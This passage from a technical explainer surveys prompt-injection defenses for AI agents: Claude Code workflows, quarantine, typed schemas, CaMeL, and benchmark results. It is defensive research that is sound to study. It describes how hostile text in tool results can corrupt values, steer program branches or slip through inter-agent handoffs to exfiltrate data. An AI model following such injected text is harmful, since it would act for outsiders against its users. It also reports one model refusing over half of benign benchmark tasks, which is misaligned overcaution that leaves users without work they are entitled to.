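A sandbox cannot stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to call. One response is to give untrusted text only to agents without powerful tools. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced dynamic workflows in Claude Code, which make this separation easier to build because one program can start a separate agent for each job. They also let untrusted text pass from one agent to another through the program's variables.

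### A program that starts other agents

According to Anthropic's documentation, in a dynamic workflow Claude writes a JavaScript program for the user's task, and Claude Code runs it in the background in an isolated environment. The program calls `agent()` to start a subagent, a separate instance of Claude with its own context and a prompt that the program supplies. Other functions start one subagent for every item in a list or run several in parallel. The subagents' answers stay in the program's variables, and the model that wrote the program gets only the final answer.

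Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives reasons for separating agents that mostly concern reliability rather than security. When Claude works through a long job in a single context, it may stop after 35 of 50 items, judge its own findings too favorably, or lose details of the original request. Subagents with narrow jobs and fresh contexts reduce these problems.

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used workflows to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of subagents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. The job took eleven days and produced about 750,000 lines of code, which passed 99.8% of the existing tests. Claude Code's progress view can show every subagent's prompt and result, but a user would have to open them one by one.

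### How the hotel's note moves between subagents

Suppose that Claude handles the travel-budget request with a workflow. One subagent reads each expense note, and another writes to the manager. In simplified form:

```
// in one record, r.note = OUTSIDER_TEXT
// reading = { approved: true or false, purpose: text }

 1  const purposes = []
 2  for (const r of expenses) {
 3    const a = await agent("Read this expense note: " + r.note, { schema: reading })
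 4    if (a.approved) continue
 5    purposes.push(a.purpose)
 6  }
 7  await agent("Tell the manager about these expenses: " + purposes)
```

The hotel's note enters a subagent's context at line 3. The subagent's answer then determines which branch the code takes at line 4 and becomes part of another subagent's prompt at line 7. Both uses of the answer are standard. Anthropic recommends workflows in which one subagent's classification determines what happens next, and workflows in which a final subagent merges the answers of many others.

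The main model wrote this program before anyone read the note and sees none of these exchanges. But the subagent at line 7 has the notification tool, and if `purpose` repeats the hotel's wording, that subagent may treat the wording as part of its task. It could then write a call that only the hotel wanted. This is still influence on code generation, but it affects a subagent instead of the main model. A false answer at line 4 is value corruption, which works even if the last subagent ignores everything the hotel wrote.

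Line 7 joins a fixed phrase to outside text, as the original database query in the expense program did, but prompts have no equivalent of query parameters. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to put third-party content only in tool results, where Claude's training makes it more skeptical of instructions. Line 7 puts that content in the prompt. If the program saved the purposes to a file and the subagent opened it with a tool, the text would at least arrive as a tool result.

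The note's text can also return to the main model if the workflow's final answer quotes it. With a setting called ultracode, Claude can run several workflows for one request, such as one to understand some code, one to change it and one to verify the change. Claude would then write the later programs with the earlier answers in its context.

### Permissions and quarantine

Depending on the permission mode, Claude Code may ask the user to approve a workflow before it starts. The user can read the script at that point, but not the text that will later fill its variables. The subagents' tool calls go through the same permission checks and sandboxing as any other call in the session.

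Anthropic recommends auto mode for workflows, so the approval classifier often reviews what subagents do. The classifier does not treat a subagent's prompt as a request from the user, because Claude Code marks the prompt as text that the program computed. Without that mark, the classifier could mistake the hotel's words at line 7 for the user's request. The mark doesn't change how the subagent itself reads those words, and it doesn't help when a user skips auto mode and approves the tools in advance, as Anthropic suggests for long runs.

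Similarly, the keyword that starts a workflow works only in a prompt that the user types, so including it in a code comment relayed into the conversation will not launch one. The comment could still influence the program that Claude writes when the user requests a workflow.

For workflows that sort bug reports or support requests, Anthropic suggests a pattern called quarantine. Subagents that read public content may not take high-privilege actions, and other subagents act on the information. The workflow has to build in this separation, because subagents otherwise follow the user's permission rules. If the user allows `notify_manager` so that the last subagent can work unattended, the rule also covers the subagents reading the notes, unless the workflow removes the tool from them. Telling them in a prompt not to use the tool would be weaker, because a hostile note might persuade them to use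 it.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested the same division on an open-source agent platform. One agent read an email and could only save a summary of it, which was all that a second agent, able to send email, could see. They took 22,899 attacks from a public competition and kept the 649 that worked against a single agent running GPT-5-mini.

| Setup | Successful attacks out of 649 |
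|---|---|
| One agent, no defense | 649, by selection |
| One agent, with JSON summaries | 92 (14.2%) |
| Two agents, with free-text summaries | 2 (0.3%) |
| Two agents, with JSON summaries | 0 |

Separating the agents accounted for nearly all of the drop in successful attacks. The difference between two successes and none is too small to attribute to JSON. The drop from 649 successes probably overstates the benefit of every setup, because the researchers selected attacks that had already succeeded once. In the Gray Swan competition, such attacks often failed on a second try even with no new defense in place.

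Injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the JSON summaries in the full two-agent setup. The summary format included free-text fields, and the researchers set their filter to record suspicious text but not block it. The acting agent received much of the hostile content but did not obey it. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written for this design, and they acknowledge that the defense would weaken if an attacker found wording that survived the summary and still worked on the acting agent.

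### What a schema check proves

A workflow can restrict what a subagent returns by passing a schema to `agent()`, as line 3 does. If the schema contradicts itself, for example by requiring a field that another rule forbids, Claude Code does not start the subagent. Otherwise, it checks the subagent's answer against the schema. After five failed attempts, a limit that developers can change, the call ends with an error that includes the last validation failure.

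The limit prevents a subagent from retrying forever, but the program still has to handle the failure sensibly. When a subagent in a parallel group stalls on every attempt, its result is an empty value, and Anthropic's sample script filters out such values. In an expense workflow, that would silently remove an expense from the total. Anthropic's built-in research workflow instead lists claims as unverified when its checking agents cannot verify them. The expense workflow could likewise send the finance assistant a list of records that no subagent could read.

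An answer that passes the check has the agreed fields and the agreed types. The check gives no evidence about who supplied the content or whether it is true. How much an attacker can do with a valid answer depends on the type:

| Field in the answer | Values that pass | Most it can carry | Can hold an instruction | Can be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, as free text | Any string | No fixed limit | Yes | Yes |
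| Nights stayed, from 0 to 30 | 31 whole numbers | About 5 bits | No | Yes |
| Project, chosen from 8 codes | 8 codes | 3 bits | No | Yes |
| Approved | True or false | 1 bit | No | Yes |

One bit distinguishes two possibilities, so a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂(*k*) bits. The hotel may be able to make a subagent pick the wrong project code, but only from codes that somebody else wrote, so it cannot add a sentence asking for a payment.

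*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that includes this measure in the labels it attaches to data. The system ranks a Boolean (a true-or-false value) below a choice from a list, and a choice below free text. A company's policy could then let an untrusted Boolean influence an important action but bar an untrusted string from doing so. This limits an outsider's influence, but control of a single true-or-false value may still be enough for an attack.

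These limits apply to a single answer. Two thousand project codes could together carry 6,000 bits, as much as 750 characters of plain text. That is harmless if the program only counts expenses per project, since nothing turns the codes back into sentences. But this combined capacity is still a good reason to limit the length of lists and the number of questions an agent may ask about the same text.

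The options also have to come from a trusted source. The hotel could not have influenced the eight project codes if Claude took them from the company's own list, but it could have written one of them if Claude collected them from the expense records.

### Agents that return only restricted types

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, removed free text from the channel between a reading agent and an acting agent. The acting agent could receive only whole numbers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a fixed list, alone or in short lists and records. They built three agents this way and compared each with an ordinary version:

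| Agent | What the reading agent passed on | Attack success without and with the defense | Tasks completed without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 31.7%, 0% | 21.8%, 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | Time slots from a fixed list | 63.0%, 0% | 90.0%, 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | Bug type, file number and line numbers | 98.9%, 0% | 68.3%, 45.0% |

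The first two agents lost nothing because their tasks never required them to read a stranger's exact words. A shopping agent can choose well from the median of many review scores, and a scheduling agent needs only times. The scheduling agent could still put a free-text meeting description in the user's calendar, because the software copied it there without showing it to the acting agent.

Bug reports are harder to reduce to numbers because much of the useful information is in the prose. One part of the bug-fixing agent read the report and named the suspicious parts of the code. A planner that had never seen the report then wrote three possible repair plans, and a judge that had seen it could return only the number of the best plan. Even with this arrangement, the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable trial and error to find suitable fields.

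The zeros in the table result more from the design than from the tests, which used one attack text per agent. An injected sentence, however persuasive, cannot reach the acting agent through a list of time slots. The guarantee covers only instructions, and the researchers explicitly exclude false information from it.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, applied the idea to agents that browse websites. Their system hides untrusted parts of a page behind labeled placeholders. To learn about a hidden part, the browsing agent sends an isolated model a question and specifies the type of answer, such as a number within a range, a date or one of up to ten options. It can send at most five questions about each part per task. Choosing the answer type for each question is more flexible than fixing the fields in advance, and closer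 to a workflow in which Claude writes a new schema for each task.

On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, three agents did about as well with the masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. The researchers then attacked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 on copies of GitLab, a site for sharing code. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defense, 8% with a warning in the prompt and never with masking. The guarantee depends on somebody labeling every source correctly. When the researchers wrongly marked one untrusted part of the page as safe, the success rate with masking rose to 6%.

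Some GitLab tasks, such as finding the email address of a project's main contributor, could not work under these rules because the answer is free text. In these cases, the system let the isolated model return a string if the user approved it. The user sees the question, the original content and the proposed answer, which is far more context than a typical permission request gives. This check still weakens as users tire of answering.

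### One reader for each piece of text

A workflow also determines how much text each subagent reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searches a folder for invoices. A separate model with no harmful tools reads each file and returns a Boolean. A hostile file can then cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it cannot change the answer for any other file.

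The expense workflow has this property because line 3 starts a new subagent for every note. If Claude saved money by giving one subagent all of an employee's notes, the hotel's text could affect how that subagent classified the airline's and restaurant's notes. Strict types would not prevent this, since every false answer would still match the schema.

Ordinary code can combine the answers by adding up amounts or counting Booleans, without reading any prose. If a subagent combines them instead, as at line 7, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues require a check that its inputs cannot contain instructions. The `purpose` field would fail that check.

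### Encoding outside text as JSON

When a subagent must read free text, Anthropic advises developers to put it in a JSON object instead of joining it to other text. JSON puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside a string, so a parser can find where the hotel's note begins and ends. In the workflow, Claude could encode the note at line 3 before adding it to the prompt.

Clear boundaries help because a model trained on a great deal of JSON has usually learned to treat a labeled field as data. But a model only tends to follow the format's rules, whereas a parser always does. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that six models mistook outsiders' text for part of the surrounding JSON structure in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks. A model that makes this mistake may treat an outsider's words as a trusted person's, and then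 carry out the user's task with false information.

*ToolHazard* found fewer successful attacks in JSON than in free text. It also found that injected text worked more often in the last writable field of a response than in earlier ones. The fields had equally clear boundaries, so both position and structure evidently affected the models.

This gives orchestration code an advantage over a model reading the same data. If the program needs the name of the person who submitted an expense, it can parse the record and read that field directly. No wording inside the note can change the name a correct parser returns. Claude should ask a subagent only about what the parser cannot extract, such as the meaning of the note.

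### Schemas for tool inputs

The schema in an ordinary tool definition covers only the tool's inputs, unlike the schema on an `agent()` call. It might require an employee number and a quarter for `get_expenses`, but it doesn't constrain the records the tool returns. Anthropic's strict mode, which enforces such schemas, is unavailable with programmatic tool calling, and it would not have checked the hotel's note anyway.

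Anthropic recommends that tools return structured data in a documented format so that Claude can write code to parse it. The tool or the program then has to check that data. For example, the program could reject an amount that is negative or not a number.

Input schemas can still help decide where outside values may go. *CapLite* (2026) uses them to find sensitive arguments, such as recipients, accounts and amounts, in tools that change something. It fills these arguments only with values that appear in the user's request. Injected text can still alter dates and the agent's final answer, but it cannot add a call to such a tool or redirect one to a recipient the user did not name. The rule is demanding because the user has to state these values in the request. The finance assistant asked the agent to notify "their manager" without giving a name, so the agent would have no permitted recipient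 unless the tool supplied one.

### Valid answers that are false

Nikolić and colleagues examined what an attacker could still achieve with restricted types by assuming that the attacker controlled every answer from the isolated model, as long as it had the right type. Most of the resulting problems only made the agent fail at its task. The two more serious problems were that the agent could change the wrong project or give the wrong person access to one.

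In the first case, the agent could not see the project names, so it asked of each project in turn whether it was the one the user meant. It acted on the first project that got a yes, so a single false answer determined the target of a real action. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

Line 4 of the expense workflow has the same weakness, because a single Boolean determines whether an expense counts. Asking a second subagent to read the same note would add little protection. It would be better for the subagent to return only the approval number, in a fixed format. The program would then look up that number in the company's records. If those records show no approval for that employee and amount, the expense counts toward the limit.

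## CaMeL: writing the program before reading untrusted data

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, has a model write the whole orchestration program before any tool runs, so no tool result can change what the model writes. This is a form of *result isolation*, which means keeping untrusted tool results away from the model that decides what the program does. An agent that receives only numbers and fixed choices from its subagents has similar protection, because it never reads an outsider's sentences.

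### The dual-LLM pattern

CaMeL builds on a design from Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides an assistant into two language models and a controller made of ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

If the user wants a summary of their latest email, the privileged model issues an instruction to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name, so the privileged model never reads the email. The privileged model then issues an instruction to summarize `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and displays it to the user.

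Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model only picks a category from a fixed list, so the controller can check the answer and pass it on. He also called the whole solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection.

Two years later, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, described a further weakness in the dual-LLM pattern and presented CaMeL as the remedy. The pattern stops untrusted data from influencing the generated code, but the data can still corrupt the values that code uses. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined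 model has to extract the address, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

### Labels and policies

CaMeL stands for "capabilities for machine learning". A capability here is a label, held outside the model, that determines where a value may go. A task runs in four steps:

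1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and makes its tool calls. When the program needs something from free text, it calls the quarantined model like a function and specifies the type of answer.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
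4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, which is a short Python function. The policy examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives two simple policies. The agent may always read the latest email, but it may send email only to a trusted address. If the address is unknown, the software can ask the user.

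Willison liked that the protection does not depend on another model recognizing attacks. The design also helps privacy, because the company that provides the planning model never sees the tool results, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

### The expense program under CaMeL

Suppose that the finance assistant makes the usual travel-budget request and also wants the sender of each bill to confirm the amount. The sender's address appears only in the expense note. The planning model might write this:

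```
# in one record, r.note = OUTSIDER_TEXT
# reading = { approved: true or false, contact: email address }

 1  limit = get_travel_limit("Q3")
 2  manager = get_manager("engineering")
 3  over, bills = [], []
 4  for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
 5      spent = 0
 6      for r in get_expenses(person.id, "Q3"):
 7          reading = ask_quarantined("Approved? Contact?", r.note)
 8          if not reading.approved:
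 9              spent = spent + r.amount
10              bills.append([reading.contact, r.amount])
11      if spent > limit:
12          over.append([person.name, spent])
13  send_email(manager, over)                          # allowed
14  for contact, amount in bills:
15      send_email(contact, "Please confirm", amount)  # refused
```

While the program runs, the interpreter might attach these labels:

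| Value | Source | Trusted | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `limit` | Company travel policy | Yes | All staff |
| `manager` | Staff directory | Yes | All staff |
| `r.note`, `r.amount` | The hotel | No | Finance and the manager |
| `reading` | The hotel's note, through the quarantined model | No | Finance and the manager |
| `spent`, `over` | Notes and amounts, plus company records | No | Finance and the manager |
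| `contact` | The hotel's note, through the quarantined model | No | Finance and the manager |

In this example, the policy for `send_email` requires that the address come from a trusted source and that its owner have permission to read everything in the message. Line 13 meets both conditions because the manager's address comes from the staff directory and the manager is allowed to read the list. The list depends on untrusted notes, but this policy lets untrusted data go to a trusted person.

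Line 15 fails both conditions. The address comes from the hotel's note, and the address's owner has no permission to read expense data. The interpreter would refuse the address whether it belonged to the hotel or a thief, because it would come from the same note either way. To make line 15 work, the company could keep suppliers' addresses in its own records and give suppliers permission to read their own bills.

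The hotel's note can't change the program because the planning model finished writing the program before the note was read. Protection against code injection depends more on the policies. The interpreter treats the note as a value, but if the program put that value into a database query, only a policy on the query tool could stop an injection. A false approval would also still work as an attack. If the note causes the quarantined model to return `approved` as true, line 9 doesn't add the bill, the employee may be left off the list, and the policy allows line 13 to send the manager the incorrect list.

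### Missing data and failed programs

CaMeL's planning model cannot see the data, so it needs information about the data's structure in advance. An ordinary agent can call a tool and read the result to find the fields it needs, but a CaMeL program must name the right fields before the tool runs. For their tests in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a description of the returned data to every tool, as CaMeL's developers had done.

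The data may also lack something the program needs, such as a contact address in the expense note. In the programs that Peters-Gill and colleagues published, the quarantined model's answer includes a Boolean that records whether the model had enough information, and the program can branch on that value. A written explanation of what was missing would help the planning model more, but the hotel could influence the wording of that explanation.

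Failed programs create a more serious conflict. When a program raises an error, CaMeL asks the planning model for a corrected version, and error messages are an effective way to get hostile text into the new program. CaMeL therefore withholds error text derived from untrusted data. This keeps the hotel's note out of the planning model's context but gives the model less information for fixing the program.

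Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, criticize this arrangement because the retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Each new attempt starts with no labels, even though it depends on what happened in the last one. Withholding text reduces the danger but gives no formal guarantee. A retry can also repeat real actions. If the expense program failed after line 13 and ran again from the start, the manager could get two emails.

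Their own agent, Randori, avoids the problem by having the model test and repair its program on artificial data. The errors it reads therefore contain nothing from an outsider, and only the finished program accesses the real accounts. But this testing can miss errors that only real data would cause. Multi-CaMeL, the extension that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, doesn't retry failed programs.

Small models also struggle with repair. *CapLite* tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and allowed up to ten rounds of repair. For eight models, more than 15% of runs still ended without a working program. The figure was 68% for Granite-4.2-8B, because the model returned no code at all.

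Follow-up requests need the same care as retries. If an earlier answer containing the hotel's words stays in the planning model's context, those words can influence the next program.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

The main evidence about CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent simulated applications with fixed tools and pairs ordinary user tasks with goals an attacker might have. The attacker's text appears in a tool result, such as an email or the description of a bank transfer.

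| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack (messages and web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

Some studies use a smaller set of 629 pairs. Researchers usually report three rates: the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed during an attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

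The revised CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The paper's first version reported 67%. Results vary widely by model. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, list CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o, which completed 53.6% of tasks without an attack and 54.5% during one, and no attacks succeeded. In their own test, GPT-4o with no defense completed 83.0% of tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL needed a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

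Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, and several groups that ran it in 2026 got lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) compared it with newer defenses across all four suites, while Garby and colleagues ran only the banking suite, with the policies on and off.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Undefended agent | Successful attacks |
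|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | Not given | 0 of 629 |
| *Kairos*, one model, policies on | 40.4% | 87.0% | 0.4% |
| *CapLite*, average of 15 models, policies on | 24.9% | 59.4% | 20 of 13,935 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | Not given | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | Not given | 0 of 231 |

In all the tests, attacks almost never succeeded and many tasks failed. Part of the difference in completion rates must come from the models and from how each group adapted the software. *CapLite* also found that runs used more tokens with CaMeL (93.7 thousand each) than without it (28.0 thousand), largely because of the repair rounds. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than lightweight defenses, since writing a program takes longer than writing a tool request.

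Garby and colleagues estimated that 97 of the 144 banking pairs need a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. A plan fixed in advance defeats those attacks without any labels. The policies matter mainly for the other 47 pairs, but very few of those attacks succeeded even with the policies off. So on this benchmark, the policies prevented only a handful of attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

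AgentDojo's standard attacks are a weak test of CaMeL's policies. They mostly try to make the agent do something new, whereas a policy is most useful when an attacker supplies a false value to a call the program already makes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found flawed success measures, software bugs and weak attacks in AgentDojo. A simple model that cleaned tool results also reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o to zero, while the agent completed 74.1% of tasks. Stopping every attack in AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence for any defense. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection of the plan does not depend on how an attack is worded.

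Researchers have since built harder tests. *AgentDyn* (2026) has more tasks in which the agent must adapt as it works. SecAlign, Meta's injection-resistant model, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but 53.4% on AgentDyn, and the attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. *AutoDojo* generates attacks that adapt to the defense, MultiAgentDojo divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents, and STEER-Bench tests false values.

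### Tasks that need a new plan

Writing the program before reading untrusted data is CaMeL's main strength, but it also causes its main practical weakness, because the program can respond to tool results only in ways the planning model foresaw. For example, if the staff directory lists the engineering manager as on leave and names a deputy, an ordinary agent would notify the deputy. The expense program has no branch for this case, so it would email the absent manager.

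Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrator delegates to specialized agents. Applying CaMeL to every agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned a result. The stronger models probably lost less because they can plan for more of these cases in advance.

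In other failures, the program continued when it should have stopped. An agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program used it. In the expense example, the tool might return second-quarter records because the third quarter was incomplete. A model reading the records could notice the mistake, but the program would add them up unless it checked the dates.

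The difficulty grows with the number of situations a program has to cover. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, with about five tool calls and four branches. Programs for computer use averaged 213 lines, with about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan handled situations that did not arise in a given run. The adapted system, CaMeL-NOVA, kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

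Some requests cannot have a fixed plan. One banking task in AgentDojo tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With the policies off, CaMeL's planning model sometimes wrote a program that had a separate instruction for each tool and used the file's text to select among them. This satisfied the request, but it also let anyone who could change the file choose the tool calls, and the attacker succeeded this way in two runs. The attack was code injection because the running program treated the file's text as commands, even though the planning model never read the file.

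Randori lets the planning model approve specific uses of untrusted data in advance, when the model's only input is the user's request. For instance, it can approve paying the account named in a bill that the user wants paid. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill from a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. No rule based on where data comes from can detect this, since the genuine bill and the false one would come from the same file.

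### False values in a fixed plan

Even when a plan is correct, an attacker can choose among its branches, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program has a step for dismissing cookie notices. When the model that reads the screen mistakes the advertisement for one, the program clicks on it and opens the attacker's site. No instruction reaches the planning model. In the terms of the expense example, this is value corruption.

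*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, which measures the problem with 101 tasks in nine areas. Across 74 attack setups, the attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an agent that chooses each step after reading the last result and 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA, so fixing the plan in advance gave almost no protection.

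CaMeL-NOVA also lacks CaMeL's policies. Foerster and colleagues left them out because writing a policy requires knowing what an action does, and a click at some point on the screen could do anything. A tool called `send_email` is much easier to restrict, so CaMeL with good policies should do better against false recipients than CaMeL-NOVA did against false buttons.

Zingrillo and colleagues also propose a defense, COBRA, which limits each branch's parameters and destinations before the program runs. For example, a branch for dismissing a cookie notice would have no permission to open another site. COBRA reduced successful attacks on STEER-Bench to zero and kept 97% of normal performance.

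Such limits help when the wrong branch does something it shouldn't. They would not stop a false approval, because the branch at line 8 of the expense program only leaves out an amount, as it should for approved expenses.

### When one CaMeL agent calls another

CaMeL's guarantee has a gap when orchestration code calls other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent separate copies of CaMeL. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. A hostile instruction in the database reached the orchestrator's program, correctly, as an untrusted value. The program then put the summary into its request to the notification agent.

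The notification agent treated that request as its user's instructions. Its planning model read the hostile text and wrote a program with an extra call that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Each copy of CaMeL had worked correctly, but the label was lost between the two agents. The final step of the expense workflow in Claude Code is structured the same way, because it adds the collected purposes to another subagent's prompt.

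Multi-CaMeL splits each request into a written instruction, which may not depend on any tool result, and values from tools, which travel with their labels in a separate channel. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the names of these values. In the expense workflow, the instruction would be "tell the manager about the attached expenses", and the expense purposes would be the attachment.

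Averaged over five models, attacks on MultiAgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate copies used the gap between agents. Closing that gap lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points.

Newer models make these averages harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defense, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection.

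### What a program's behavior reveals

An outsider may learn private information from what a program does, even if no message contains it. Suppose the expense program emails the hotel only when the employee is over the limit. When an email arrives, the hotel can infer that the employee is over the limit, whatever the email says.

CaMeL can catch the simple version of this because the interpreter tracks that the call depends on private data. But Garby and colleagues found a gap in this tracking, which is that the interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program assigns it a value. An assignment in a branch that does not run leaves the old label in place, yet the unchanged value can still reveal which branch ran. A variable can therefore depend on a secret but have a public label.

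Retries can also leak information, because whether a policy blocks a program may depend on a secret. A retry can then reveal one bit, and an attacker who can cause repeated retries could extract the secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues prove that their own language prevents such leaks within a run, except for what an observer can learn from a program that fails to finish.

These leaks require a program that already has the wrong structure. An attacker who controls only a tool result cannot introduce that structure, because the planning model works from the user's request. Garby and colleagues also found a fault that ordinary programs could trigger much more easily. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a string, the interpreter treated the resulting string as trusted. Programs often build strings this way. If the expense program did so for the address at line 15, the check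 on the address's origin would no longer work.

### *Operationalizing CaMeL* and the work of writing policies

Somebody has to write and maintain a security policy for every tool. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden, along with the problem of users tiring of approval requests. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, was worried about ordinary users having to think about security policies.

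Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, considered what a company would need in order to use the system. They propose sorting actions into three levels of risk:

- Reading open data needs only a basic check of its origin.
- Changes within the user's own environment need a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted.
- Irreversible or outside actions, such as payments and emails, need full checks and approval with more than one form of identification.

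This would reduce the number of approval requests. Tallam and Miller base the idea partly on a claim that CaMeL rejects every call with untrusted arguments by default, which overstates how strict CaMeL is. A policy can treat each argument differently, as in the expense program, where the manager is allowed to receive an untrusted list.

Tallam and Miller also object that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, although a user might paste in hostile text. They suggest screening requests for suspicious links and phrases, and checking the agent's final answer for instructions that might mislead the user. Both checks address real gaps but depend on recognizing an attack, and they note that filters for known phrases block fewer than 30% of new jailbreak strategies.

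To reduce information leaks, they recommend limiting how many times a loop can run when the count depends on private data, returning errors in a fixed structure, and making sensitive operations take the same time regardless of the data. To save money, they suggest reusing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with an ordinary parser where the data has a clear format. They report savings of up to 50% in tokens and time from internal tests, but don't describe the tests. Reusing plans could also improve security, since someone could review a plan once before hundreds of people ran it.

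They also suggest giving the quarantined model many documents at once, such as 100 receipts. This would weaken the expense program, because one hostile receipt could then affect the amounts reported for the other 99.

Finally, they want companies to write policies in a dedicated language, so that people can test and reuse them, and they want mathematical proof that the interpreter enforces them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) later made some progress toward these goals. CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT examines the whole program before any tool runs and can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network.

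If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model a sequence of steps that leads to the violation and prompts it to repair the program. No tool has run yet, so this feedback cannot contain untrusted data, and the planning model can read all of it. The method simplifies loops and sometimes rejects a safe program. It leaves rules that depend on actual values to CaMeL's runtime checks.

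## CapScope and PlanTERS: limiting permissions before untrusted text is read

CaMeL fixes the whole program before untrusted data arrives, so the agent cannot easily change its plan in response to a result. A looser approach fixes only the agent's permissions in advance. The model can still read each result before choosing its next step, but hostile text in a result cannot give it new permissions.

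Most coding agents start with far broader permissions. An agent that runs with a developer's privileges can change any file the developer can, just by naming it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test cannot also change the project's pipeline. It adds that separation designs and runtime checks remain untested in software repositories, where documentation often contains commands that an agent should run.

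### How CapScope hands out permissions

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, provide a small test of this kind. Their system, CapScope, works with a team of coding agents in which an orchestrator delegates jobs to the others. It handles permissions in three stages:

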